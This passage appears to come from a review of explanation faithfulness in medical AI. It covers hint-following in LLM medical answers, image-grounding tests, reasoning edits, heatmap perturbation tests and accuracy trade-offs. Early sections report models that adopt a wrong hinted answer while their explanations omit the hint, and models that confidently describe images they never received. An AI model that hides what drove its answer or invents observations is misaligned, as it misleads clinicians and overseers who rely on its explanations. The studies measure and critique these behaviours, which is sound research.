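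*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) found that answer position hardly affected three commercial models on 100 medical exam questions, but an explicit hint, such as "The correct answer is option B", had a large effect. When the hint was wrong, Claude 4.1 Opus chose the hinted option in 80% of cases, ChatGPT-5 in 74% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while the other two models' almost never did. It isn't surprising that a model defers to a user who states the answer, but a clinician reading an explanation that omits the hint would see only medical reasons.

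Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, compared two kinds of hint on 8,627 text-only questions. One was a fabricated clinical claim that supported a wrong option, and the other simply asserted that the option was correct. They then checked 1,153 of the questions for any mention of the hint in the visible response:

| Model | Chose the wrong option after fabricated evidence | Chose it after a bare assertion | Response omitted the evidence | Response omitted the assertion |
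|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 63% | 73% | 10% | 73% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 43% | 62% | 54% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 49% | 52% | 87% |

The bare assertion changed more answers than the fabricated evidence did, but fewer responses mentioned the assertion. Of the responses that left it out, 61% to 88% had adopted the wrong option. Models mentioned the fabricated evidence more often, but that doesn't necessarily show faithfulness, because a model may repeat a false finding simply as part of the case.

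These models write a long reasoning text before the response. In the two models that make this text public, it mentioned the hint in 81% to 98% of cases. The response is therefore a much less complete account than the reasoning text, and GPT-5.4 users can read only the response.

Reasoning that never mentions a hint can still lead a model to the hinted answer. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 40 such texts from the smallest model, all ending in the hinted answer. They cut each one off at various points, attached the first part to the same question without the hint, and let the model finish. The wrong answer typically reached a probability of 0.5 about a third of the way through the text when the hint used fabricated evidence, and about 70% of the way through when it was a bare assertion. The written steps thus helped produce the answer, although a reader could not have learned from them where the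 error came from. The experiment did not include reasoning from unhinted questions for comparison, so the later rise may partly reflect when the model usually settles on an answer.

*Position, Not Provenance* (Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Moll and colleagues, *Evaluating Reasoning Faithfulness in Medical Vision-Language Models using Multimodal Perturbations* (2025). Moll and colleagues gave chest X-ray models hints in the form of a fake radiologist's opinion, a leaked answer or a box drawn on the image. Text hints changed the explanations more than image hints did, and accurate answers did not reliably come with good explanations.

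### Removing or replacing the image

A model's description of an X-ray should depend on the X-ray, but language models can also describe images they were never given. Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, tested this by asking models about missing images in 20 fields, including medicine. On average, the models tested, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described the missing images without expressing doubt more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose missing scans, heart tracings and skin photographs, Gemini 3 Pro named diseases, including heart attacks and melanoma, far more often than it reported a normal result.

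They also trained a small text-only model on questions about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same collection, it outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average by using patterns in the wording. Some of its explanations were indistinguishable from the reference explanations. A model can therefore give a correct answer and a convincing explanation without using the image. The experiment doesn't show whether models ignore images they are given. Testing that requires comparing a model's answers to the same question when the image is changed.

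*Beyond Accuracy* (Zafar, Murali and Vashist, 2026) compares the answers that three versions of a 7-billion-parameter model gave to 400 medical questions when shown the correct image and when shown another one. On the pathology questions, the version without medical training was right 62% of the time with the correct image and 62% with a random one. Across all the questions, 68% to 74% of responses made claims about the image that went beyond the question. In 38% to 43% of responses, the model made such a claim but gave the same answer when it received another image.

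Zafar and colleagues call these claims ungrounded, which is too strong for questions with only two possible answers. If two patients both have a normal liver, a model that correctly interprets both scans should answer "yes" to "Is the liver normal?" each time. The measure also compares only the answers, so it would miss any change in the descriptions from one image to another.

A model's confidence is no better as a warning that the image is missing or wrong. *Rethinking Closed-Ended Medical VLM Evaluation* (2026) reports an average confidence of about 0.79 in yes-or-no answers when the image was missing or black, and 0.90 when it came from an unrelated case. The share of "yes" answers did fall, from 49% with the real image to about 30% with a black or unrelated one.

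Training can reward a model for using the image. In *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?*, Zafar, Murali and colleagues (2026) gave a model one point for a correct answer and half a point if its answer changed when they replaced the image with a similar one that had a different correct answer. Accuracy rose from 56.5% to 63.3%. But when the researchers scrambled the image, the trained model kept its answer 70% of the time, compared with 52% before training. The model also gives no reasons for its answers, so the experiment doesn't show whether this training would make written explanations more faithful.

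### Editing the reasoning

Researchers can test whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning written before it by changing that reasoning. Lanham and colleagues introduced this approach for general language models in 2023. They inserted mistakes into the reasoning or cut it short.

Bhowal and colleagues applied it to two medical vision-language models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, using 1,000 radiology questions for each. Another language model changed one clinical detail in the reasoning and worked out which answer the new version implied. The researchers then put the edited text where the model's own reasoning would have been and let the model write only the answer. The table shows how often it gave the implied answer on closed questions, most of them yes-or-no, where the edit called for a different answer:

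| Detail changed | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Any | 73.5% | 61.6% |
| Finding present or absent | 86.0% | 74.3% |
| Size | 72.5% | 63.5% |
| Left or right | 17.2% | 47.4% |

Rewording the reasoning without changing its clinical content altered only 3.3% and 0.5% of answers, so the models were responding to the content. The left-or-right results come from only 29 and 38 questions, but they suggest the side named in the text often has little connection to the answer.

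The overall percentages are easy to overrate because LLaVA-Med's reasoning averaged about 11 words, such as a remark that the heart appears enlarged. When the question is whether the heart is enlarged, reversing that remark practically supplies the new answer. The experiment shows that the models use text placed before the answer, but not that the original text mentioned everything in the image that mattered. The results also depended heavily on how the text was presented. When the researchers labelled it "your own earlier finding" in the prompt, LLaVA-Med adopted the implied answer only 16% of the time.

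*Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* seems to reach the opposite conclusion. Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested 14 language models on written medical questions. They deleted, reordered or altered steps in the reasoning and let the models continue from there. The median change in accuracy was about zero. They also compared asking for reasoning first with asking for the answer directly in nine general and medical models. Asking for reasoning first lowered accuracy by a median of 0.4 percentage points.

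The two experiments are compatible. Bhowal and colleagues reversed a finding and required an immediate answer, while Xu and colleagues often left most of the reasoning intact and let the model work out the answer again from the unchanged question. Average accuracy can also stay the same if some answers improve and others get worse. Text before the answer can evidently steer it, but the model often doesn't need that text to reach the same answer.

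### Changing the facts of the case

Xu and colleagues also edited the questions, for example by changing "mild" to "severe", "reports fever" to "does not report fever", or the patient's age. When they changed a question from acute to chronic mountain sickness, one model's reasoning still addressed the acute form, and its answer recommended the same drug. Across the 11 models whose reasoning they could read, neither the reasoning nor the answer reflected the edit in 72.9% of cases.

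That figure alone is weak evidence about faithfulness. Two clinicians reviewed 197 edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them, so keeping it was usually reasonable. A model might also have taken the new detail into account without repeating it.

The cases in which the answer changed are more informative. The written reasoning mentioned the new detail in 10.5% of all cases, and in 2.9% it mentioned the detail and the answer changed. By subtraction, the answer changed without any mention of the detail in 16.6%. The reasoning for about 85% of the changed answers therefore omitted the only thing the researchers had changed. In some of these cases, the models may have been reacting to wording rather than clinical facts, because they changed their answers almost as often after harmless edits. The 11 models were also fairly small, with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

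Another test is to remove the facts an explanation cites. Bolla, Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, had six models answer 150 exam questions and name the clinical concepts behind each answer. They removed each concept from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the removals changed the answer. The share was 21.2% when the original answer was correct and 39.8% when it was wrong. They take this as a sign that correct answers often rest on shortcuts.

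A simpler explanation is that a typical case contains several signs of the same disease, so a doctor who used all of them could still make the diagnosis without one. The models also varied when asked the same question repeatedly, giving their usual answer in 73% to 96% of runs. The score counts every change of answer as evidence that the concept mattered, so questions that a model is unsure about, and more often gets wrong, will tend to score higher. Asking the unedited question again the same number of times would show how many of the changes were due to chance.

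### Claims that a clinician can check

Xu and colleagues call reasoning "decorative" if it doesn't affect the answer. They distinguish this from unfaithful reasoning, which misdescribes what produced the answer, and note that decorative text may still help a reader check the answer. Unlike a heatmap, a sentence can describe a thin line along the upper left lung with no lung markings beyond it, which a radiologist can then look for. If the line is there, it supports the diagnosis whether or not the model used it, and if it is missing or on the other side, the radiologist has found an error.

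Comparing a written reason with the image checks the description rather than the model's reasons. A true sentence about the edge of the lung would pass the check even if the model had based its diagnosis on a chest drain. The reader also needs the image and the skill to interpret it. Someone whose skin photograph failed to upload may have no way to tell that the melanoma in the reply is invented. A later section covers whether clinicians make such checks.

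Reasoning text can also help catch errors even when it is incomplete. Linzmayer and Elhadad had a second language model look for answers that a misleading hint had influenced. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of unhinted answers, it caught 78% of the influenced ones from gpt-oss-120b's reasoning, but at most 32% from any model's visible response. They wrote the second model's instructions after studying the same data, so it may do worse on new cases. Providers of the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, so hospitals that use those models can check only the response.

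## Measuring faithfulness and comparing the two approaches

In the tests of written reasons, researchers changed a fact, a hint or an image and recorded whether the answer changed. Perturbation tests apply the same idea to heatmaps. If a region matters as much as the heatmap indicates, removing it should change the prediction more than removing a region the heatmap marks as less important. Researchers can run these tests on any heatmap, so they can use them to compare intrinsic and post hoc explanations directly.

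### Deletion, insertion and patch flipping

A deletion test on a scan has four steps:

1. Rank the regions of the scan from most to least important according to the heatmap.
2. Paint over the top-ranked regions, usually a few per cent of the scan at a time.
3. Run the model on each altered scan and record the probability of the diagnosis.
4. Plot that probability against the share of the scan removed, and measure the area under the curve.

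A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a small area is better. An insertion test starts from an empty or blurred scan and restores the regions in the same order. Here a large area is better, because the probability should recover early.

On tissue slides, a tester can leave patches out instead of painting over them, as HIPPO does. Jamshidi Idaji, Hense and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Attention Heatmaps*, call their version patch flipping. They sort a slide's patches by importance, divide them into 100 groups and remove one group after another. They do this twice, once starting with the most important group and once with the least important. If f is the model's output and X_m the slide after m groups have gone, then

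area = (1/100) Σ_m f(X_m), for m from 0 to 100

score = area (least important first) − area (most important first)

A higher score means a more faithful heatmap. On the three-patch slide, the contributions to the cancer logit rank the patches A, C, B. Removing A first lowers the logit from 0.9 to −3.27, and removing C next leaves only B, with a logit of −4. In the reverse order, removing B raises the logit to 4.91, and removing C leaves only A, with a logit of 6. The attention weights give A and B the same rank, so the tester has to break the tie:

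| Ranking | Patches removed | Logit, most important first | Logit, least important first | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contributions (A, C, B) | 1 | −3.27 | 4.91 | 8.2 |
| | 2 | −4 | 6 | 10.0 |
| Attention, B before A | 1 | 4.91 | 1 | −3.9 |
| | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4.0 |
| Attention, A before B | 1 | −3.27 | 1 | 4.3 |
| | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6.0 |

Reversing a ranking swaps the two curves and changes the sign of the gap, so random rankings score zero on average. The attention map scores below zero when the tester places B first, and the tester could not learn from the weights that A should go first.

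The test uses only the order of the patches. The Shapley values (5.04, −4.05 and −0.09) also rank them A, C, B, so they get the same score as the contributions, although the numbers differ greatly. A heatmap can therefore pass while giving a poor idea of how much each region matters. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues suggest also testing the sizes of the values, in units of the model's output.

### Sixty comparisons on tissue slides

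Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues ran patch flipping on ten prediction tasks. Four were classification tasks: finding breast cancer metastases in lymph nodes, distinguishing two types of lung cancer, and detecting HPV infection or a TP53 mutation from tissue appearance. Two tasks predicted continuous molecular scores, and four predicted survival in different cancers. For each task, they trained three architectures: the attention model of Ilse and colleagues, a transformer, and a Mamba model, which reads the patches as a sequence. They trained each architecture on patch features from two pretrained networks, for a total of 60 settings.

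The comparison covered six explanation methods and a random ranking. Attention maps were the only built-in explanation. The others were relevance propagation, integrated gradients, squared gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, and a simple perturbation method called Single. Single gives the model one patch at a time and uses the output as that patch's importance. On the three-patch slide, it would give 6, −4 and 0.

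Explaining a molecular score requires a reference point, much as integrated gradients requires a baseline. One of the two scores measures a defect in DNA repair and has a clinical cut-off of 42. The researchers trained the models to predict the score minus 42, so that a positive importance meant evidence for a value above the cut-off.

The outputs have different units in different tasks, so the raw test scores can't be averaged. The researchers instead ranked the seven candidates on every slide, from 1 (most faithful) to 7, and averaged the ranks:

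| Method | Mean rank over all settings |
|---|---|
| Single | 1.8 |
| Relevance propagation | 2.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 2.8 |
| Attention, squared gradients, gradients times input | 4.4 to 5.9 |

Ranks can exaggerate tiny differences, so they also calculated an effect size for each pair of methods. They took the difference between the two methods' scores on each slide and computed

r = z/√n

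where n is the number of slides on which the scores differ, and z measures how far the balance of positive and negative differences departs from chance. They called values below 0.2 negligible, those from 0.2 to 0.5 weak to moderate, and those above 0.5 strong. Averaged over all settings, the top three methods beat the other three with strong effects. Differences among the top three were weak to moderate. Attention maps fell into the same group as random rankings, and the researchers judged them unfaithful in almost all cases. A second measure of effect size, based on medians, gave the same two groups.

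Relevance propagation did best on transformers, while Single did best on the attention and Mamba models. For kidney cancer survival with a transformer, for example, relevance propagation had a mean rank of 1.4 and Single had 2.3. For the DNA repair score with an attention model, Single had 1.5 and relevance propagation had 2.1, though the effect size was negligible.

Attention did relatively well on metastasis detection, where it did not differ significantly from integrated gradients in one of the attention-model settings and one of the Mamba settings. This task also best fits the assumption Ilse and colleagues made when they proposed reading the weights, because a single tumour patch makes a slide positive. A TP53 mutation has no such patch, and the evidence for and against it may be spread over the whole slide.

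Single has a slight advantage in this test because, like the test, it runs the model on a slide with patches missing. Relevance propagation and integrated gradients don't do this and still clearly beat attention, so the main result doesn't depend on that advantage. Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues also argue that leaving out patches never produces an unnatural input. That is less certain near the end of the test, because the models were trained on samples of 2,048 patches per slide, whereas the last steps leave only 1% or 2% of the slide's patches, and the model receives an array of zeros for the empty slide.

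The result counts against attention weights but not built-in explanations in general, because the study did not include Additive MIL, whose patch scores can be positive or negative. The two approaches also overlap when an attention model ends in a single linear layer, because relevance propagation with fixed attention weights then returns each patch's contribution to the model's output, as on the three-patch slide. A laboratory that already uses such a model could therefore get a much better heatmap without retraining it.

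The researchers also compared heatmaps with measurements of gene activity at known positions in the tissue. They cut four breast cancer slides into small areas and trained a transformer to predict the total activity of a gene in each area. The training data didn't include where within an area the gene was active. For the gene FASN, the maps from Single, relevance propagation and integrated gradients had correlations of 0.54 to 0.78 with the measured activity on three of the four slides. For ERBB2, the correlations ranged from about 0.15 on one slide to 0.64 on another. Attention maps matched the measurements less well for both genes. This comparison measures plausibility, though against a laboratory measurement instead of an expert's opinion. A model could predict a gene's activity from tissue that often occurs alongside it, and a faithful map would then miss the places where the gene is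 active.

More faithful maps can also suggest that a model relies on shortcuts. For slides from patients with HPV, the researchers counted the types of cell in the 10% of patches with the highest relevance. In one group of slides, these patches contained many inflammatory cells outside the tumour, and every slide in the group came from the tonsil. HPV-related tumours often arise there, so the model may have recognised the organ rather than the effects of the virus. Transplanting tonsil tissue into slides from other sites, as Kaczmarzyk and colleagues did with fat, would test this.

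### A built-in selector against LIME and SHAP

Yang and colleagues report the opposite outcome for SMILE, the model whose selectors pass only part of each input to the classifier. They kept the regions that an explanation marked as important, removed everything else, and measured how far the probability of the predicted diagnosis fell. They also measured stability, as the largest change in the explanation after a small change to the image. Lower is better for both:

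| Images | Measure | LIME | SHAP | SMILE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 CT scans | Fall in confidence | 36.4% | 48.1% | 30.2% |
| COVID-19 CT scans | Instability | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.22 |
| Glaucoma images | Fall in confidence | 12.0% | 15.1% | 9.2% |
| Glaucoma images | Instability | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.27 |

Yang and colleagues applied LIME and SHAP to a different network from SMILE, with the same encoders but no selector. The table therefore compares two combinations of network and explanation, and the difference could come from either the network or the explanation.

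Differences in how the networks were trained may affect the comparison. SMILE's training penalised wrong diagnoses made from the selected regions alone, which is almost the same task as the test, while the other network learned from complete scans. If a tester blanks out most of a scan, the second network's confidence may fall because LIME chose the wrong regions, or because the network was not trained on mostly blank scans. Training the second network on randomly masked scans before explaining it would make the comparison fairer.

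SMILE's own result is also puzzling. Its classifier normally receives only the selected regions, so removing the rest of the scan should hardly change the diagnosis. The 30.2% fall suggests that either the baseline was the classifier's confidence on the complete scan, which SMILE doesn't use for diagnosis, or the selector picked different regions when given the masked scan. The description of the test doesn't make clear which. The paper also gives the number of selected CT patches as 30 in the main text and 60 in the appendix. This discrepancy matters because keeping more of the scan makes the test easier.

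The stability results are weak evidence of faithfulness, because a heatmap that was identical for every patient would get a perfect score of zero. LIME is also at a disadvantage because it uses randomly altered copies of the image, so its explanation can change even when the image doesn't.

The two studies don't contradict each other, because Jamshidi Idaji and colleagues tested attention weights rather than a hard gate, and compared them with methods that Yang and colleagues did not try. The CT comparison also gives no good estimate of how much more faithful a hard gate makes the explanation.

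Some new designs combine the two approaches in a single heatmap. Zhang, Nejdl and Tang (2026), in *SAP-ViT*, describe a medical image transformer whose logit is an exact sum over output patches:

logit = b + Σ_i α_i Wᵀe_i

Here e_i contains the final features of patch i, α_i is its attention weight, and W and b are the classifier's parameters. As in other transformers, e_i may contain information from elsewhere in the image. To find out where that information came from, the researchers freeze the trained model and train a second network. This network takes the output patches with the highest attention weights and estimates which input patches resemble the information they contain.

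The sum is intrinsic, but the map a doctor sees is post hoc because it comes from the second network. Zhang and colleagues call the map approximate and don't claim that it recovers the true contribution of each input patch. The map also loses the sign, because the weights α_i that select the output patches are the same for every diagnosis. Training pulls the second network's estimate for each output patch towards the input patch at the same position, so the map may favour that position even when the information came from another. The exactness of the sum doesn't prevent this, so the map needs the same perturbation tests as Grad-CAM.

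### The choice of what replaces a removed region

A tester who removes a region from an X-ray or MRI scan has to replace it with something. A black square on a bright organ may look like a disease, or be unlike anything in the network's training data. A fall in the network's confidence can then result from the square rather than from the loss of the tissue under it.

Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, compared four ways of removing image regions from breast MRI scans. Their transformer classified scans as no lesion, benign or malignant, and they tested heatmaps on 116 scans. They filled regions with a value darker than anything in the scans (black), a value brighter than anything in the scans (white), or the darkest value in the same scan. The fourth method, attention masking, leaves the pixels unchanged and makes the transformer ignore the patch.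 The table shows the area under the deletion curve for some of the heatmap methods, where lower is better. Gradient attention rollout and Grad-SAM both combine attention weights with gradients.

| Ranking | Black | White | Darkest value in the scan | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.409 | 0.476 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.332 | 0.323 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.342 | 0.327 | 0.336 |
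| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.373 | 0.377 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.383 | 0.388 | 0.417 |

With black squares, the best method beat random removal by only 0.009, and HiResCAM did slightly worse than random. All the areas were close to one third, about what guessing among three diagnoses would give. The squares evidently ruined the prediction wherever they were placed. With attention masking, the best methods beat random removal by 0.176.

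Poolpol and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods depends strongly on the kind of removal, but the table supports a weaker claim. Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout led in every column. Their order changed, but their confidence intervals overlapped. The kind of removal had a much larger effect on whether the test could distinguish a good heatmap from a random one. Researchers who used only black squares could easily have concluded that none of these methods worked. The network was only moderately accurate (57% of scans correct), and the order might differ for a better one.

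The same study helps to explain attention's poor results on tissue slides. Grad-CAM's maps are specific to one diagnosis, while attention maps are not. To compare the methods on equal terms, the researchers averaged Grad-CAM's maps over the three diagnoses, using absolute gradients so that evidence for and against would not cancel. Its deletion area rose from 0.336 to 0.475, which was worse than the 0.407 of the last layer's attention weights. Much of Grad-CAM's advantage therefore came from being specific to one diagnosis. That specificity is still an advantage for a doctor who wants to know why the model called a lesion malignant. On the slides, however, gradients times input also gave signed scores and still ranked well below the top three, so the lack of a sign can't be the only reason for a low rank.

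The test is harder to misread when the fill is more realistic. Afshar, Hashembeiki and colleagues (2024), in *IBO*, trained an image generator on healthy lymph node tissue and used it to paint over the regions that a heatmap marked as important. They compared this with five simpler fills on 100 image patches containing tumour, using seven methods related to Grad-CAM. When they removed the regions chosen by the best method, the average probability of tumour along the curve was 0.53 with generated tissue and 0.37 with the average colour, so part of the drop with the average colour probably came from the fill itself.

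The best and worst of the seven methods were the same under all six fills, but the order in between changed. Grad-CAM++ came second with black squares, third with generated tissue and fifth with the other four fills. Afshar and colleagues argue that generated tissue gives the right order, because it placed five of the seven methods in the same position as a reference ranking, compared with three for the best alternative. However, the reference ranked methods by how well their heatmaps overlapped the tumour outline. This measures plausibility, so agreement with it doesn't show that a test of faithfulness works. Five of the methods also had almost identical overlaps, between 0.644 and 0.648, so their order in the reference is close to arbitrary.

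Replacing a region with generated tissue also changes what the test measures. The generator was trained only on healthy tissue, so the test measures what the model would predict if the region were healthy. This is useful for a tumour but less so for a region that the model counts as evidence against cancer, because the generator replaces healthy tissue with more healthy tissue and the prediction may hardly change.

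One can also change the network so that it is used to the fill. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, train a mask together with the classifier:

masked image = M × image + (1 − M) × noise

The mask M is close to 1 where the image stays visible and close to 0 elsewhere. The noise in the hidden areas has the same average brightness and spread as the image. The classifier learns from both the masked and the complete image, and training penalises differences between the features it computes for the two. The noise should therefore not confuse it the way a black square would. However, the mask restricts only the prediction made from the masked image. When the classifier receives the complete image, it can use everything in it. Formby and colleagues rely on insertion and deletion tests to support the mask as an explanation,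 but a good result with their own noise would not show how the network responds to another fill.

### Training a network to produce better heatmaps

Developers can also include the heatmap in the training objective. This mixes the two approaches, since a post hoc method such as Grad-CAM computes the heatmap but training shapes the network around it. The brain tumour study by Akter and colleagues, described in the opening section, did this without using any tumour outlines. If g(x) is the heatmap of image x and T a random crop or flip, the heatmap of the altered image, g(T(x)), should match the altered heatmap of the original, T(g(x)). For image i in a batch, the added loss is

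L_i = −log [ exp(sim(T_i(g(x_i)), g(T_i(x_i)))/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(T_i(g(x_i)), g(T_j(x_j)))/τ) ]

where sim is the cosine similarity and τ a constant, set to 0.5. The loss is small when the two heatmaps of the same image resemble each other more than they resemble those of other images.

After Akter and colleagues trained the model with a loss meant to make its heatmaps more consistent, the hottest point fell on the tumour more often, but faithfulness did not improve on every measure. The share of heat inside the tumour outline rose from 11.2% to 18.0%, so most of it still lay outside. Results for individual tumour types were also mixed. For meningiomas, the deletion area improved from 0.69 to 0.41, while the insertion area worsened slightly, from 0.96 to 0.90. For gliomas, insertion improved from 0.81 to 0.92, but the score on the test that removes whole regions worsened from 0.42 to 0.39.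 Many of these differences are smaller than the variation between the five subsets of patients. Akter and colleagues did not measure how consistent the heatmaps became.

A heatmap can move while the network keeps using the same evidence. Each cell in the last feature grid draws on a wide area of the image, so a network trained to highlight the edge of a lung could store information about a chest drain in the cells corresponding to that edge. Covering the drain would then still change the diagnosis.

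In *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) added a loss that penalized a chest X-ray network when its explanations highlighted the wrong areas. Radiologists had drawn boxes around seven kinds of abnormality, such as an enlarged heart or fluid around the lungs. The added loss was the share of the hotter half of the Grad-CAM map that fell outside these boxes, multiplied by a constant α. Faruqui and Dubey trained 224 networks with different versions of the loss and values of α from 0.25 to 1.

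In their example of fluid around the lungs, the ordinary network's heatmap covered large parts of the image, while the new network's was concentrated near the boxes. Across all the diseases, a larger α put more of the total heat inside the boxes. But the share of the hotter half that lay inside them, which the loss is meant to increase, fell as α increased. The formula may be part of the reason, because it first turns each heatmap value into 0 or 1, and a hard cut-off passes on no gradient. Selectors have the same problem with a top-k choice.

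Faruqui and Dubey call the heatmap's overlap with the boxes "spatial faithfulness", but they ran no perturbation test. Their results show that training can move a heatmap towards where radiologists look. Covering the boxed areas of the images and running both networks on them would show whether the new network depends on those areas more than the old one.

A heatmap can also be optimised for the perturbation test itself. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) searches for rankings that maximise insertion area minus deletion area. This is reasonable if importance means the effect of removing a region, since the search then looks for the ranking that best fits that definition. However, the score is no longer independent evidence, because the ranking may exploit peculiarities of the fill. The study therefore evaluates its rankings with two kinds of perturbation and, for the best methods,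 also measures the smallest perturbation that changes the predicted class. SMILE's selections would benefit from a similar check, with a fill and a classifier that were not used to train the selector.

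## Whether building the explanation in costs accuracy

Perturbation tests measure how well an explanation matches its model, but a hospital also needs to know whether building explanations into a model makes its diagnoses worse. Rossberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Explanations*, call this question contentious. Some researchers expect more transparent models to be less accurate because they are simpler, while others reply that this loss rarely appears in practice.

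### What each argument proves

The argument for a trade-off compares two sets of functions. Let F contain every function that an unrestricted network can compute, and let F₀ contain those that also obey the constraint, for example that the logit is a sum of separate patch scores. Since F₀ is part of F,

lowest error in F₀ ≥ lowest error in F

No training method can violate this inequality, but the two sides may be equal. SoftCAM's constraint rules out no models when the classifier is linear, so both versions of ResNet-50 give identical diagnoses. By contrast, a model that only adds up a fixed score for each digit cannot recognise sets that contain two consecutive digits.

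The inequality also compares the best function in each set, and training on a limited number of patients rarely finds that function. A flexible network can learn accidental patterns in its training cases and then do worse on new cases. A constraint that excludes some of those patterns may raise accuracy even if it also excludes the best function. Javed and colleagues suggest that this is why Additive MIL sometimes beat the unconstrained models, since pathology datasets often contain fewer than a thousand slides.

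Yang and colleagues give a mathematical version of this idea for SMILE. They bound the gap between a model's error on new patients and its error on the N training patients. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

√[(Σ_m I(X̃^m; X^m) + 1) / N]

where I(X̃^m; X^m) is the information that the selected inputs retain about data type m. With 100 patients, cutting the retained information from 15 units to 3 halves the bound, from 0.4 to 0.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that selecting inputs need not carry an intrinsic accuracy penalty. The bound supports only part of that conclusion, because it says nothing about the training error. A model that discards the whole scan has almost no gap, since it guesses equally badly for old and new patients.

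Rudin argues from the number of good models. She considers what she calls the Rashomon set, which contains every model whose error is close to the lowest:

error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε

A limited dataset is often too small to show which of several similarly accurate models is best. With 100 test patients and an accuracy of about 85%, the standard error is 3.6 percentage points, so a model that scores 82% and one that scores 88% could easily rank in the opposite order on the next 100 patients. Rudin reasons that if the set of similarly accurate models is large and varied, it probably includes one that people can understand. As evidence that such sets are common, she points out that very different algorithms often perform similarly on the same data.

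This makes an accurate, readable model plausible but doesn't prove that one exists for a given disease. Rudin only "suspects" that large sets are common. A model in the set may still be worse than the best by up to ε, and it may be hard to find. Statistical uncertainty also shrinks as data accumulate, so a larger study may reveal a loss of accuracy that a small one missed.

Rudin's firmest claim concerns structured data with meaningful features, such as ages and laboratory values. In a project to predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Readable models helped the team find errors in the data, and correcting those errors improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did. For images, where single pixels have no such meaning, she cites prototype networks that were about as accurate as the networks they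 were built from, but acknowledges that they are harder to train.

The size of any loss also depends on how short the explanation has to be. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), which includes a dataset of skin lesions, accuracy always rose when the explanations became less concise. A bottleneck limited to five findings may have quite different accuracy from one allowed fifty, though both are interpretable by design.

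### Paired comparisons

The most informative experiments change only the explanatory part of a network and keep the data and other layers the same. Few do this perfectly. In the table below, the concept bottleneck rows come from the knee experiment by Koh and colleagues and from *When Do Language-Grounded Explanations Help?* (2026), which grades pain in sheep from their faces and tests both kinds of network under one protocol. The breast cancer rows compare Mirai, an opaque network that predicts future cancer from mammograms, with a readable alternative that Donnelly, Moffett and colleagues describe in *AsymMirai* (2024). Ding, Su and colleagues later tested both models on their own selection of patients in *SideAge-RiskNet* (2026).

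Kappa measures agreement with the correct grades beyond what chance would produce, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Design with a built-in explanation | Task | Measure | With it | Without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive MIL | Breast cancer metastases | AUC | 0.846 | 0.750 |
| Additive MIL | Type of lung cancer | AUC | 0.941 | 0.946 |
| Additive MIL | Type of kidney cancer | AUC | 0.983 | 0.978 |
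| MedicalPatchNet | 14 chest X-ray labels | AUC | 0.902 | 0.911 |
| SMILE, first encoder | Glaucoma grade | Kappa | 0.692 | 0.654 |
| SMILE, second encoder | Glaucoma grade | Kappa | 0.724 | 0.701 |
| Concept bottleneck | Knee arthritis grade | Error (lower is better) | 0.42–0.44 | About the same |
| Concept bottleneck | Pain in sheep | Kappa | 0.524 | 0.609 |
| AsymMirai, designers' test | Breast cancer within 1 year | AUC | 0.79 | 0.84 |
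| AsymMirai, designers' test | Breast cancer within 5 years | AUC | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| AsymMirai, outside test | Mean over 1 to 5 years, 4,480 examinations | AUC | 0.657 | 0.740 |
| AsymMirai, outside test | The same, 248 examinations from another hospital | AUC | 0.587 | 0.647 |

The largest gain, on breast cancer metastases, is probably due largely to a weak baseline. Javed and colleagues used a small image network first trained on ordinary photographs, and their attention model reached an AUC of only 0.750. Kaczmarzyk and colleagues used features from better pretrained networks, and their best attention model made no errors on the same task, leaving no room for improvement. Javed and colleagues also made additive versions of plain averaging and of TransMIL. Across the three slide collections, the additive constraint raised the AUC in five of nine comparisons and lowered it in four, with changes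 from −0.020 to +0.096. Javed and colleagues reported no error bars, so the smaller changes may be due to chance.

The chest X-ray comparison is unusually well controlled because Wienholt and colleagues trained MedicalPatchNet and its counterpart, EfficientNetV2-S, with the same layers, images and settings. Their headline result is an AUC of 0.907 for MedicalPatchNet and 0.908 for EfficientNetV2-S, but it covers only the ten labels for which radiologists had outlined the findings. The results for ten and fourteen labels imply that MedicalPatchNet's AUC was about 0.03 lower, on average, for the other four, which include pneumonia. Across all fourteen, it detected 76.3% of positive cases, against 79.8% for EfficientNetV2-S, with slightly fewer false alarms.

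Mean AUC stayed between 0.900 and 0.911 whether the image was divided into squares of 64, 128 or 256 pixels or left whole, although pneumonia detection improved noticeably with larger squares. On photographs with several objects, the gap between MedicalPatchNet and the ordinary network was slightly wider. The accuracy lost to the constraint therefore seems to depend on how far apart the relevant evidence lies, and an average over many findings can hide the loss.

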